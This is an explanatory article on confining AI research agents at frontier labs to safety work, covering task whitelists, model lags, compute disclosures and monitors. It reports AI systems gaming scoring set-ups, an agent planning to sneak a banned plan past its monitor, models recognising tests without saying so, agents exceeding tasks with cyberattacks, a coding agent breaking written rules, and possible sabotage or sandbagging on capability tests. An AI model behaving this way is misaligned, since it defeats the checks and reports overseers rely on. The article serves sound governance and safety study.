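# Usage restrictions and monitoring to keep AI research agents on safety tasks

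## AI research agents inside the labs and the case for confining them to safety work

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, over many steps with little human direction. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, run large numbers of these agents on their own work, much of which goes into building the next generation of models. One hope is that the agents will also do most of the research needed to make later models safe. Several proposals would confine agents to this safety research. Some limit the work people may give them, some require companies to record or publish what the agents are doing, and some give outsiders access to check.

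### What the agents do all day

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides AI model development into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and choosing what to try next.

An agent's job usually starts with a person's request, which can be vague. In one case from the essay, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

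Other jobs look more like experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold figure isn't a forecast for real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

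People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from picking a direction to communicating the findings, and high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

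That division of labour may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher could have done better. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

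All of this is internal deployment, meaning a company's use of an AI model for its own work, often before or without public release. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, lists three differences from public use: the safeguards may be weaker, the model may have wider access to the company's code and systems, and the company can use it in ways customers never see, including to automate AI research.

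Some of the agents' work is safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluation and monitoring. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, or cheaper to build and run. The two differ in purpose, but the hourly work can look exactly the same, and the crashing training jobs could have been part of either.

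### How much of the research they do

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and where its computing power goes. To measure how much of the research AI performs, Anthropic borrowed a rating scale from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5.

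| Level | What AI does in the task |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
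| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude works at level 3 or above in more than 90 percent of the work, including the 26 percent it leads. No measured part of the work has reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone.

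The company reported these figures about itself, using a scale whose inventors call their own ratings "quite subjective". The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely a person directs the work, and two honest raters could easily disagree about that. Still, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is hard to explain by generous rating. OpenAI's figures, which measure effort instead of rating tasks, also show heavy use. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agent effort was still below the human total.

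None of this measures how much AI speeds up research, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites an outside evaluator's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

### The argument for confinement

The argument starts from the companies' plans to automate research. OpenAI's Superalignment programme of 2023 aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and sets a target of March 2028 for a full automated AI researcher. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the appeal of automating alignment research. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little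 time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Agents that matched the best human experts at alignment research could do at least as well as those experts, and much sooner.

But nothing limits such an agent to safety research. OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Safety research and other AI research require largely the same skills, so whoever assigns the tasks determines the balance between them.

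Equal effort on capabilities and alignment research may not bring equal progress. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, calls this the asymmetric speedup. Capabilities research has scores that an agent can work to raise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, the best published score rose from around 20 percent in 2024 to above 85 percent by early 2026. A model can't easily fake a high score on such a test, so the score can also serve as a training signal. Alignment research mostly lacks such scores, because honesty and a willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone measure. Tests of them can also mislead, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal workings found signs that it recognised the test in 29 percent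 of transcripts, while the model mentioned this in only about 1 percent.

Then there is compounding. Lermen writes *C* for the research ability of the automated researchers and supposes that they improve it at a rate roughly proportional to what it already is:

*dC/dt = kC*, which gives *C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ*.

That is exponential growth, because better researchers build better researchers. Lermen concedes that slow experiments, finite data, a shortage of hardware or a lack of new ideas could break the pattern. But if it holds even for a while, a safety field that starts a little behind ends up far behind. Confining agents to safety work is meant to take their labour out of this loop. An agent working on safety raises *C* only to the extent that its results are also useful for capabilities.

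Carlsmith is more hopeful about what agents can do for alignment. He distinguishes work measured by a rising number, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, in which researchers run experiments that others can check. Humanity has a good record of judging such work. Companies could automate empirical research first and use it to test ways of evaluating conceptual research. He also expects evaluation problems to somewhat slow the automation of capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them.

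Lermen and Carlsmith disagree about how much of alignment research experiments can settle, though both accept that raising a score on a metric is easier. Carlsmith's optimism is also conditional. He lists too little time, and too little compute (computing power, counted in hours of AI chip use), money and staff, among the serious ways automated alignment could fail, and says he has no clever answer to them. So a reader who finds Lermen too gloomy about metrics can still want a rule that reserves agents and chips for safety.

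The case for confinement is weakest in its evidence that automation would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. That evidence rests on the nature of the tasks, and nobody has measured the two rates of progress side by side. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes metrics for doing so, treats the question as unresolved. Compute is a plausible reason for doubt. OpenAI names it as a possible constraint on its research, and if large training runs set the pace of capabilities work, more agents will speed that work up less than Lermen fears. Confinement is reasonable as insurance against capabilities advancing faster than safety, but that outcome is not an established forecast.

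### Objections to restricting the agents

The most practical objection is that restrictions also slow safety work. Safety researchers use the same clusters and training code as everyone else. If a rule had kept agents from fixing the crashing training jobs, the safety experiments among those jobs would have waited too. Sending doubtful tasks to a person for approval would add delays, since Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck. Strict confinement would also be expensive for the company. In one sample week in July, only about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety, so most of the agents' current work would have to stop or go back to people.

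A narrower restriction may just move the work to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra limits on its Astra models after tests suggested advanced hacking ability. Help Net Security reported that the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by about 59 percent, while the allotment to other models rose by about 17 percent and made up most of the difference. The case shows how quickly a large company can redirect its chips, but because the limits were a security measure, it is weak evidence of how a rule written for research would work.

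Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning applies to any restriction that puts only one firm at a disadvantage.

Usage rules also have a limit. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that harmless-looking actions can still require dangerous capabilities. An agent that does expert safety research has the abilities of an expert AI researcher whatever its assignment. Confinement governs only what the agent works on, so a company that relied on it alone would still have a powerful and perhaps untrustworthy system on its network.

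### How confinement can fail, and what the controls address

A company might announce that its agents will do only safety research. This restriction would fail most simply if managers assigned the agents other work, either openly or by defining safety too broadly.

The agents can also drift from the task. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents went beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends tools to catch agents that badly misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

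Even if everyone follows the rules, the results of safety work can still go into making stronger models. This gain in capability is called capability spillover. In an April 2026 safety experiment, for example, Anthropic had agents investigate how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A method for doing this could also help a company train the stronger model to be more useful.

Drift is mainly a job for security and for monitors that watch individual actions. Anthropic screens every agent action on its main platform before it runs, and in August blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to Raj. The controls proposed for keeping research on safety mainly address the other two failures, the choices of managers and the reuse of results:

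- A task whitelist lists the kinds of work that agents may do, and the company refuses everything else or sends it for approval.
- A model lag makes a company wait a set time before it uses a new model for AI research.
- A research-direction log records what questions agents work on, for whom, with what data and to what end, so that others can review it.
- A public report of the compute split gives the shares of a company's compute that go to customers, capabilities research, safety research and other uses.
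- A safety floor requires a minimum share of compute for safety research, and some versions add a duty to publish the results.
- An external audit lets outsiders test the company's claims, sometimes through embedded evaluators, who have access close to that of an employee.

No company has publicly said that it confines its research agents to safety work, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover agents used across AI research as a whole. Anthropic has come closest, with a temporary restriction on new models. According to The Straits Times, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so during those days the new model may do safety research while older models continue all other work. *Same Song, New Ticker*,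 a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

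## Sorting research tasks into safety and capabilities

Every control on research agents depends on someone deciding which work counts as safety research. A task whitelist has to name the permitted tasks, and a safety floor achieves nothing if a company can meet it by relabelling training runs as safety work. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, so for those two weeks a job's label determines whether the newest model may work on it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs verified records of what a company's compute is for. This includes limits that don't mention compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

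### Three possible tests

The purpose test classifies a task by its stated reason, so any task meant to make AI safer counts as safety research. A reviewer needs only the request and can decide before the work starts. But anyone can write down a good reason, and even when the reason is honest, the reviewer can learn little from it about how the company will use the result.

Under the output test, a reviewer classifies work by what it produces. Evaluations, monitors, safeguards and explanations of a model's inner workings count as safety, while training methods, training datasets, faster code and more capable models count as capabilities. Outputs are harder to misdescribe than purposes because the reviewer can inspect them.

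The effect test counts a task as capabilities research if its results would let frontier models (the most advanced ones) do more, or do the same with less compute. This test most closely matches the reason for confining agents to safety tasks, but it requires a forecast. Nobody knows what an experiment will contribute before running it, and it often remains unclear for months afterwards.

Anthropic has published two experiments in which agents did alignment research with little human direction. Both began as safety projects but are hard to classify as safety or capabilities research.

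### Training a strong model with a weak one

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for the problem people may face later of supervising AI systems more able than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision in April. Each had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, code storage and a server that scored its ideas. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and then chose its own experiments.

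The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

*PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)*

*W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and *C* is the best score the strong model could reach with correct labels. If *W* is 60 and *C* is 80, a PGR of 0.23 means *S* is about 65, and a PGR of 0.97 means *S* is just above 79.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents took five more days, and 800 hours of combined work, to reach 0.97. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. Their conclusion is limited because they deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment research lacks.

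The results also generalised unevenly to other tasks. The agents developed their best method on chat tasks, and it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, although it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Some agents also gamed the set-up. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

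A good method would almost certainly help build stronger models if it worked at scale. The PGR measures how well the strong model does chat, maths and coding tasks, so a method that raises it gets more ability out of a model without using correct labels. Companies lack correct labels for some of the skills they most want, such as planning research, which no program can grade. Anthropic suggests that better methods could train agents on "fuzzier" tasks, such as scoping research projects. It wants that skill for alignment, but an agent that has it could probably scope capabilities projects too.

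The one trial on a production model suggests the opposite. The result of the effect test therefore depends on whether it is applied to the particular method the agents found, which has no demonstrated effect on a frontier model, or to the line of research, which could have a large effect.

### Fixing ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents with a more routine job, which was to look for training methods that reduce ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support) and reward gaming, or reward hacking (satisfying a measure of the goal instead of the goal itself).

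For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submit the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the result went to a forum and leaderboard open to all five agents. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

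The score was again the share of a gap closed, this time between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues report that the agents' best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward gaming, with the other eight failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

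The agents' best method also outscored the best human idea on all seven failures that people attempted. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

In another trial, closer to the real job of making a new model safe, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The measurements cover only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

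There is little sign that the fixes themselves made models more capable. The team rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, maths or following instructions. Among the ten winning methods, knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight and maths scores did so for seven, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could miss a drop of around 11 points. Any one of the falls could be noise, but a fall in all ten suggests that the methods do make models worse at following instructions.

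For sorting research, this check looks for the wrong kind of change. It rejected methods that made a model worse but would have passed one that made a model much more capable. Anyone worried about spillover needs a check that flags gains and uses far more questions, because a gain of two or three points would matter to a company but is too small for this check to detect.

Whether a fix counts as safety or capabilities work also depends on the failure. A model that stops making up claims, or that ignores instructions hidden in a document, is more useful to customers, so fixing either failure is close to improving the product. It is harder to see how reducing social bias would speed up development of the next model.

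The research system is the easiest part to reuse for capabilities work. In its loop of surveying, proposing, training and scoring, only the benchmarks and some of the rules are specific to safety. If maths and coding tests replaced the safety benchmarks, the same agents would be doing capabilities research. Anthropic has released the system's code so that others can align their own models, and they could make the same substitution. A fix can therefore count as safety research under the effect test even when the system that found it does not.

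### Six hard cases

The tests disagree about other common tasks as well. The verdicts below are judgements, and those in the last column are forecasts.

| Task | Purpose test | Output test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Safety: people keep control of models stronger than themselves | Capabilities: a training method | Capabilities, if it works on frontier models |
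| A fix for reward gaming | Safety: the model does what people intend | Capabilities: a training method or dataset | Probably capabilities: training on scored tasks works better |
| An interpretability tool that speeds debugging | Safety, if a safety team wants it for finding hidden flaws | Safety: an explanation of the model's workings | Capabilities: engineers repair training runs sooner |
| A dangerous-capability test | Safety: the company learns what a model could do in the wrong hands | Safety: an evaluation | Safety, unless the company trains models to score higher |
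| A misuse classifier | Safety: it blocks harmful requests | Safety: a safeguard | Safety: the model gains no ability |
| Cheaper inference for a monitor | Safety: the company can afford to watch more agents | Capabilities: faster code for running models | Capabilities, if the same code makes other models cheaper to run |

All six tasks pass the purpose test, but so would nearly anything a safety team requests, so it is a poor test to use alone. A company could have agents work full-time on making inference cheaper, sincerely intending to use it for a monitor, and then use the faster code for every model it runs.

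The output test catches the inference work but can exclude alignment research, much of which changes how models learn. A reviewer who treats every training method as capabilities research would exclude both of Anthropic's experiments. The same reviewer would approve the interpretability tool, even if its main users turned out to be the engineers building the next model.

Reward gaming is perhaps the hardest of the six to sort. Companies train models by rewarding high scores, and a model that games the score learns the wrong thing, so a company that wants a better coding agent has to fix reward gaming whether or not it cares about safety. But the winning fix in the August study came with a ten-point drop in the small model's maths score. The drop was within the margin of error, and a two-billion-parameter model is a weak guide to a frontier one, but the result is a reason not to assume that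 every such fix makes models more capable.

Only the misuse classifier counts as safety research on all three tests without a condition. Even so, good safeguards may make a company willing to release a stronger model sooner. The effect test sensibly excludes this, because otherwise any success in safety research could count as capabilities research.

### A strict rule based on effects

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and then shift it away from capabilities research. It applies a strict version of the effect test, classifying compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also helps safety. The central examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models to support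 these activities.

Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard and that many edge cases exist. They don't think the exact line matters much, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labelled as something else.

Taken literally, the rule would put four of the six tasks on the capabilities side: weak-to-strong supervision, the reward-gaming fix, the interpretability tool and the cheaper inference. The harm from this depends on the control. In a public report, the company would only look less interested in safety than it is. Under a cap on capabilities compute, the four projects would compete with training runs for the same limited compute, and a company under commercial pressure would probably cut the safety projects first. Under a safety floor, the company would get no credit for those projects, so it would have a reason to put its agents on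 research with no bearing on how anyone trains a model. Such research may well be less useful for safety.

The word "any" also makes the strict rule apply regardless of the size of the safety benefit or the side effect. The rule would exclude an agent that greatly improves the oversight of strong models and incidentally saves engineers an hour a week, even though that agent does more good than one that makes a tiny safety improvement with no side effects.

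There is still a good argument for a strict rule. If a rule allows work that is "mostly" safety, every manager with a borderline project can argue that it qualifies, and the company knows more about the project than whoever judges that argument. A rule without this exception leaves less to argue about, and if it wrongly blocks a project, the mistake at least doesn't accelerate capabilities.

Dean and Larsen sometimes loosen the strict wording. They define non-capabilities research as research with "minimal" capability side effects, and they count running models internally as safety if it has no "significant" ones. The interpretability tool would fail under "any" but might pass under "significant". A regulator would have to choose one threshold and explain how to measure it. "Significant" seems better for a safety floor, which aims to get useful safety research done, while "any" is easier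 to defend for a cap.

### Mixed research and what a regulator can know

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic about separating safety research from capabilities research. The forecasting group, whose blog also carried Dean and Larsen's proposal, expects most research to mix the two. It also points out that a regulator knows less than the company about what any piece of research is for.

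The regulator's lack of information has an obvious remedy, which is to let an auditor read the code and question the researchers. The auditor can then find out whether a "monitoring" project is really about serving customers more cheaply. But more access won't settle whether weak-to-strong supervision is safety research, because the researchers themselves don't know how much it will help future models.

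The AI Futures Project would rather avoid having to sort research by making companies publish the work they count towards a safety minimum, so that competitors share any capability gains. It also describes an alternative that it considers competitive with this approach. Auditors would confirm that the compute goes to safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The required safety share would depend on this estimate. Estimating the gains suits mixed research better than a yes-or-no classification, but it is harder to do, and the company would still hold most of the information the auditors need.

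IFP, a US think tank, would instead specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere when they cross one. A regulator could then allow research that makes a monitor cheaper to run without deciding whether it is safety research. But the regulator would have to judge how dangerous each activity is, which may be no easier.

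The two Anthropic experiments support the view that research often serves both safety and capabilities, but plenty of work is still easy to label. A training run for the next flagship model is capabilities research by any definition. If such runs use most of a company's research compute, the classification of borderline projects will barely change the total for capabilities, but it could greatly change the much smaller total for safety.

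### Sorting with AI classifiers and human reviewers

People can't read every job when tens of thousands of agents are working at once, so Dean and Larsen propose that AI systems classify the work alongside them. An AI classifier can read the code and data behind each job, apply the same written rule every time and refer doubtful cases to a person. It can also check whether an agent's description of a job matches the code.

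Chen and colleagues built a system that did some of this. One monitor read the code for each proposed method and approved it only if the method used no test data, no data from a larger model and nothing copied from a frontier model's behaviour. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's short paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an important detail. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited the code needed a new approval.

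After the runs, another AI check flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent had re-run the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. One agent planned to defend its data as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. An agent could disguise capabilities work as safety work in the same way, so a classifier that reads only task descriptions would be easy to fool.

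The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that Chen and colleagues found, and they don't estimate how much they missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal its attempts, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The monitors also had a fairly factual job. Code can show whether a program calls a larger model, but not whether a training method will help next year's models.

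There appear to be no published figures on how often AI classifiers and human reviewers agree when sorting research into safety and capabilities, or on how often either is wrong. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could hold error to about 6 percent, but this is an estimate for the whole disclosure, not a measured error rate for the sorting.

Even a small error rate would distort the measured safety share, because safety research is a small part of the total. Suppose that 6 percent of research compute goes to safety, as in Anthropic's sample week in July, and that a classifier labels 95 percent of each kind of work correctly. Of every 100 hours of compute, it would label 5.7 hours of safety research and 4.7 hours of capabilities research as safety. The company would report a safety share of about 10 percent instead of 6, and nearly half of the work counted as safety would be capabilities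 research. Human reviewers could correct much of this by checking only the jobs labelled as safety, starting with the largest.

A company could measure the problem fairly cheaply by asking safety researchers, capabilities researchers and outsiders to label the same sample of jobs independently, and could publish how often they agree. A year later, it could trace which results from jobs labeled as safety had gone into training its production models. Reviewers would then have some evidence about which kinds of safety work tend to advance capabilities, and would depend less on forecasts.

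## Task whitelists and limits on which models may do research

A company with a task whitelist decides which research tasks an agent may do before the agent starts work. No company appears to have described using one for research agents, but ordinary computer access control and some related proposals suggest how it would work.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a safety researcher wants an agent to test a new training method for honesty. The method trains a model on examples in which it admits it doesn't know something, in the hope that it will make fewer false claims.

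The researcher first files a request that lists the question, the model the agent will train, the data, the amount of compute and the people who will receive the results. The reviewer has only the researcher's word for the purpose, and a product team that wanted more accurate answers for customers could file nearly the same request. Requiring more detail can block early research, which is often vague. A requirement to submit a full plan would have excluded the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

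An AI classifier or a person compares each request with the whitelist, and the list's wording can decide the outcome. For example, an agent might ask to train a model to be more honest. If the list allows "evaluations of honesty", the request fails because it involves training. If the list allows "research that makes models more honest", the request passes, but so does a project to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, which would improve almost any commercial agent. A company could compromise by allowing honesty training on small models and having a person review requests for larger ones.

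Once the request passes, the company gives the agent only the data, code and compute that the task needs. For the honesty test, that might mean a small open model, some questions with known answers, basic training code and a few hundred chip-hours. The agent couldn't open customer data or the weights of the newest model. This step probably matters most, because a limit built into the software holds even when an agent ignores its instructions. The Tech Trenches commentary gives a first-hand account of running coding agents every day under a written list of prohibitions. One agent broke a rule written in capitals and twice pushed code to a remote repository.

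An agent with tightly restricted access can still do prohibited research. The same training code works on any data, so an agent that swapped the honesty questions for maths problems could do capabilities research under the same permission. It could also start other agents, which would need to inherit its limits. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record which agent started each job and which further jobs it launched, and a whitelist would need the same records.

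Access limited to small models can also be too narrow to answer a research question, because a method that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one. Anthropic found this with its agents' best weak-to-strong method. So if the small-model results look good, the researcher will ask to repeat the test on a production model.

That request goes to a named approver, who is accountable for the decision. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a usefully narrow exception, though it applies to new models rather than tasks. In an emergency, an auditor could authorise early use of one named checkpoint (a saved version of a model) to deal with one specific incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. An approver could similarly limit approval of the honesty test to one method on one model for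 one run.

An approver's incentives can make them too lenient or too strict. One who reports to the head of product has a reason to approve a doubtful project that might improve the product, while one who is blamed for every leak, but never for a safety experiment that didn't happen, will refuse too much. Approvers may also have too many requests to review carefully. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents made one request a day and only 1 percent needed human review, approvers would face 300 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of reading a day, and ten minutes isn't long to judge a training method.

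Finally, the permission expires, either on a set date or when the compute runs out. Expiry matters because projects drift. By the third week, the agent may have started tuning the method, without approval, to recover the maths score that fell when the model became more honest. Someone would notice this when considering a renewal, unless renewals are automatic. But if the permission expires halfway through a training run, the company may lose the run.

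### The result is free to travel

A task whitelist restricts the tasks given to an agent, but not how people use the results. Suppose an agent assigned to safety research finds that a method works, writes a report and loses its access. The next day, an engineer on the product team could read the report and, without breaking any rule, use the method to train the company's next flagship model, making it more reliable at long coding jobs.

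The main weakness of task whitelists is that the classifier screens requests before the research begins, while most capability spillover happens afterwards, when people decide how to use the findings. Better classification won't fix this. People can copy a training method from a few pages of text, so taking away the agent's access at that point achieves little.

A company could also restrict the results, for instance by keeping them inside the safety team until an approver releases them. That might work for an interpretability tool that only the safety team needs. It works badly for the honesty method, which can make deployed models more honest only if the company uses it in training. Those models would then also get any capability gain the method produces.

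A whitelist can keep agents from working directly on capabilities, which would be a large change from current practice, but their safety work could still help capabilities. How much a whitelist slows a company down depends on how much of the agents' permitted work can be reused for capabilities.

### Restricting users or models instead

A company could restrict agents by user, letting only certain people, such as the safety team, direct them. This is the easiest restriction to enforce, since a request normally comes from someone's account. But it ignores what the agent is asked to do. A safety researcher could launch a capabilities project, and an infrastructure engineer couldn't have an agent repair the cluster that runs the safety experiments.

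A restriction by model bars the newest or strongest models from research but allows older ones to do it. An auditor then needs to know which model did the work and when its training ended, which is much easier to establish than a project's purpose. An older agent could run the honesty test however anyone classified the test, but it could also work on any capabilities project, because the restriction limits the researcher's ability rather than the subject of the research.

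Task restrictions also vary in strictness. Under IFP's thresholds, a company would face no limit until its automation became risky, and could then move resources to serving customers or building applications. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* is less strict still, since a company could follow all its recommendations while its agents worked full-time on capabilities. It recommends that companies use tools to catch badly misused compute, thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft.

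### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project has proposed a strict model lag, under which AI research could be "conducted or assisted" only by AI systems that finished training some months earlier. The project's best guess for the wait is nine months. As worded, the rule also covers a model that helps a human researcher, and a company couldn't avoid it by renting a rival's newest model.

One reason for the lag is the risk of sabotage. A capable, misaligned model that helps build its successor could corrupt the research or train the successor to share its goals. The rule delays this risk by keeping less capable models on this work for longer.

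The other reasons are more political. Companies would probably release each model before using it for research, which would give society time to react. The rule would also have the largest effect if AI were improving itself quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen may accept it because they expect it to impose little burden.

Lermen's equation for compounding progress, *dC/dt = kC*, shows why the effect depends on speed. With a lag of *L*, progress today depends on the agents that existed *L* months ago:

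*dC/dt = kC(t − L)*

Research ability *C* still grows exponentially in the long run, but at a lower rate *r*, which satisfies *r = ke⁻ʳᴸ*. The table gives the resulting doubling times for a slow and a fast case.

| Wait before a model may do research | Doubling time, slow case | Doubling time, fast case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 month |
| 14 days | 6.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 7.2 months | 2.0 months |
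| Nine months | 10.7 months | 4.3 months |

A nine-month lag makes slow progress about 1.8 times slower and fast progress more than four times slower. The equation leaves out human researchers and the supply of chips, so the real effect is probably smaller while people still do much of the work.

The AI Futures Project's own, more detailed model gives a similar result. In it, progress under the lag is faster at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones than under rules that require companies to spend most of their compute on customers and safety. This favours the lag because the forecasters think extra time is most valuable late on, when the risks are greater and the available AI can do more for safety. In the later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on capabilities compute about as highly as the lag, or slightly higher. They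 would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect over the long term.

The AI Futures Project is unsure whether to exempt safety work. It would ideally make exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Auditors already have to decide whether a model's activity counts as AI research, which the group thinks is doable with practice. An exemption would also require them to decide whether that research is for safety, which is harder.

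Even without exemptions, a nine-month-old agent could still run the honesty test on a brand-new model, because the rule limits only which models do the research. But the older agent would be a worse researcher, and perhaps a worse monitor of the new model's behaviour. The group also suggests combining the lag with its publication rule, so that AI could do safety research only on a reserved share of compute, and the company would have to publish the results.

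A rule based on a model's age also needs to define age. Companies can keep training a model after finishing its first version, so a nine-month-old model that was improved last week may be as good as a new one. A definition from elifland and romeo deals with this by allowing any model no more capable than those the company had nine months ago. This requires someone to measure capability, and a company could make a model underperform on the tests.

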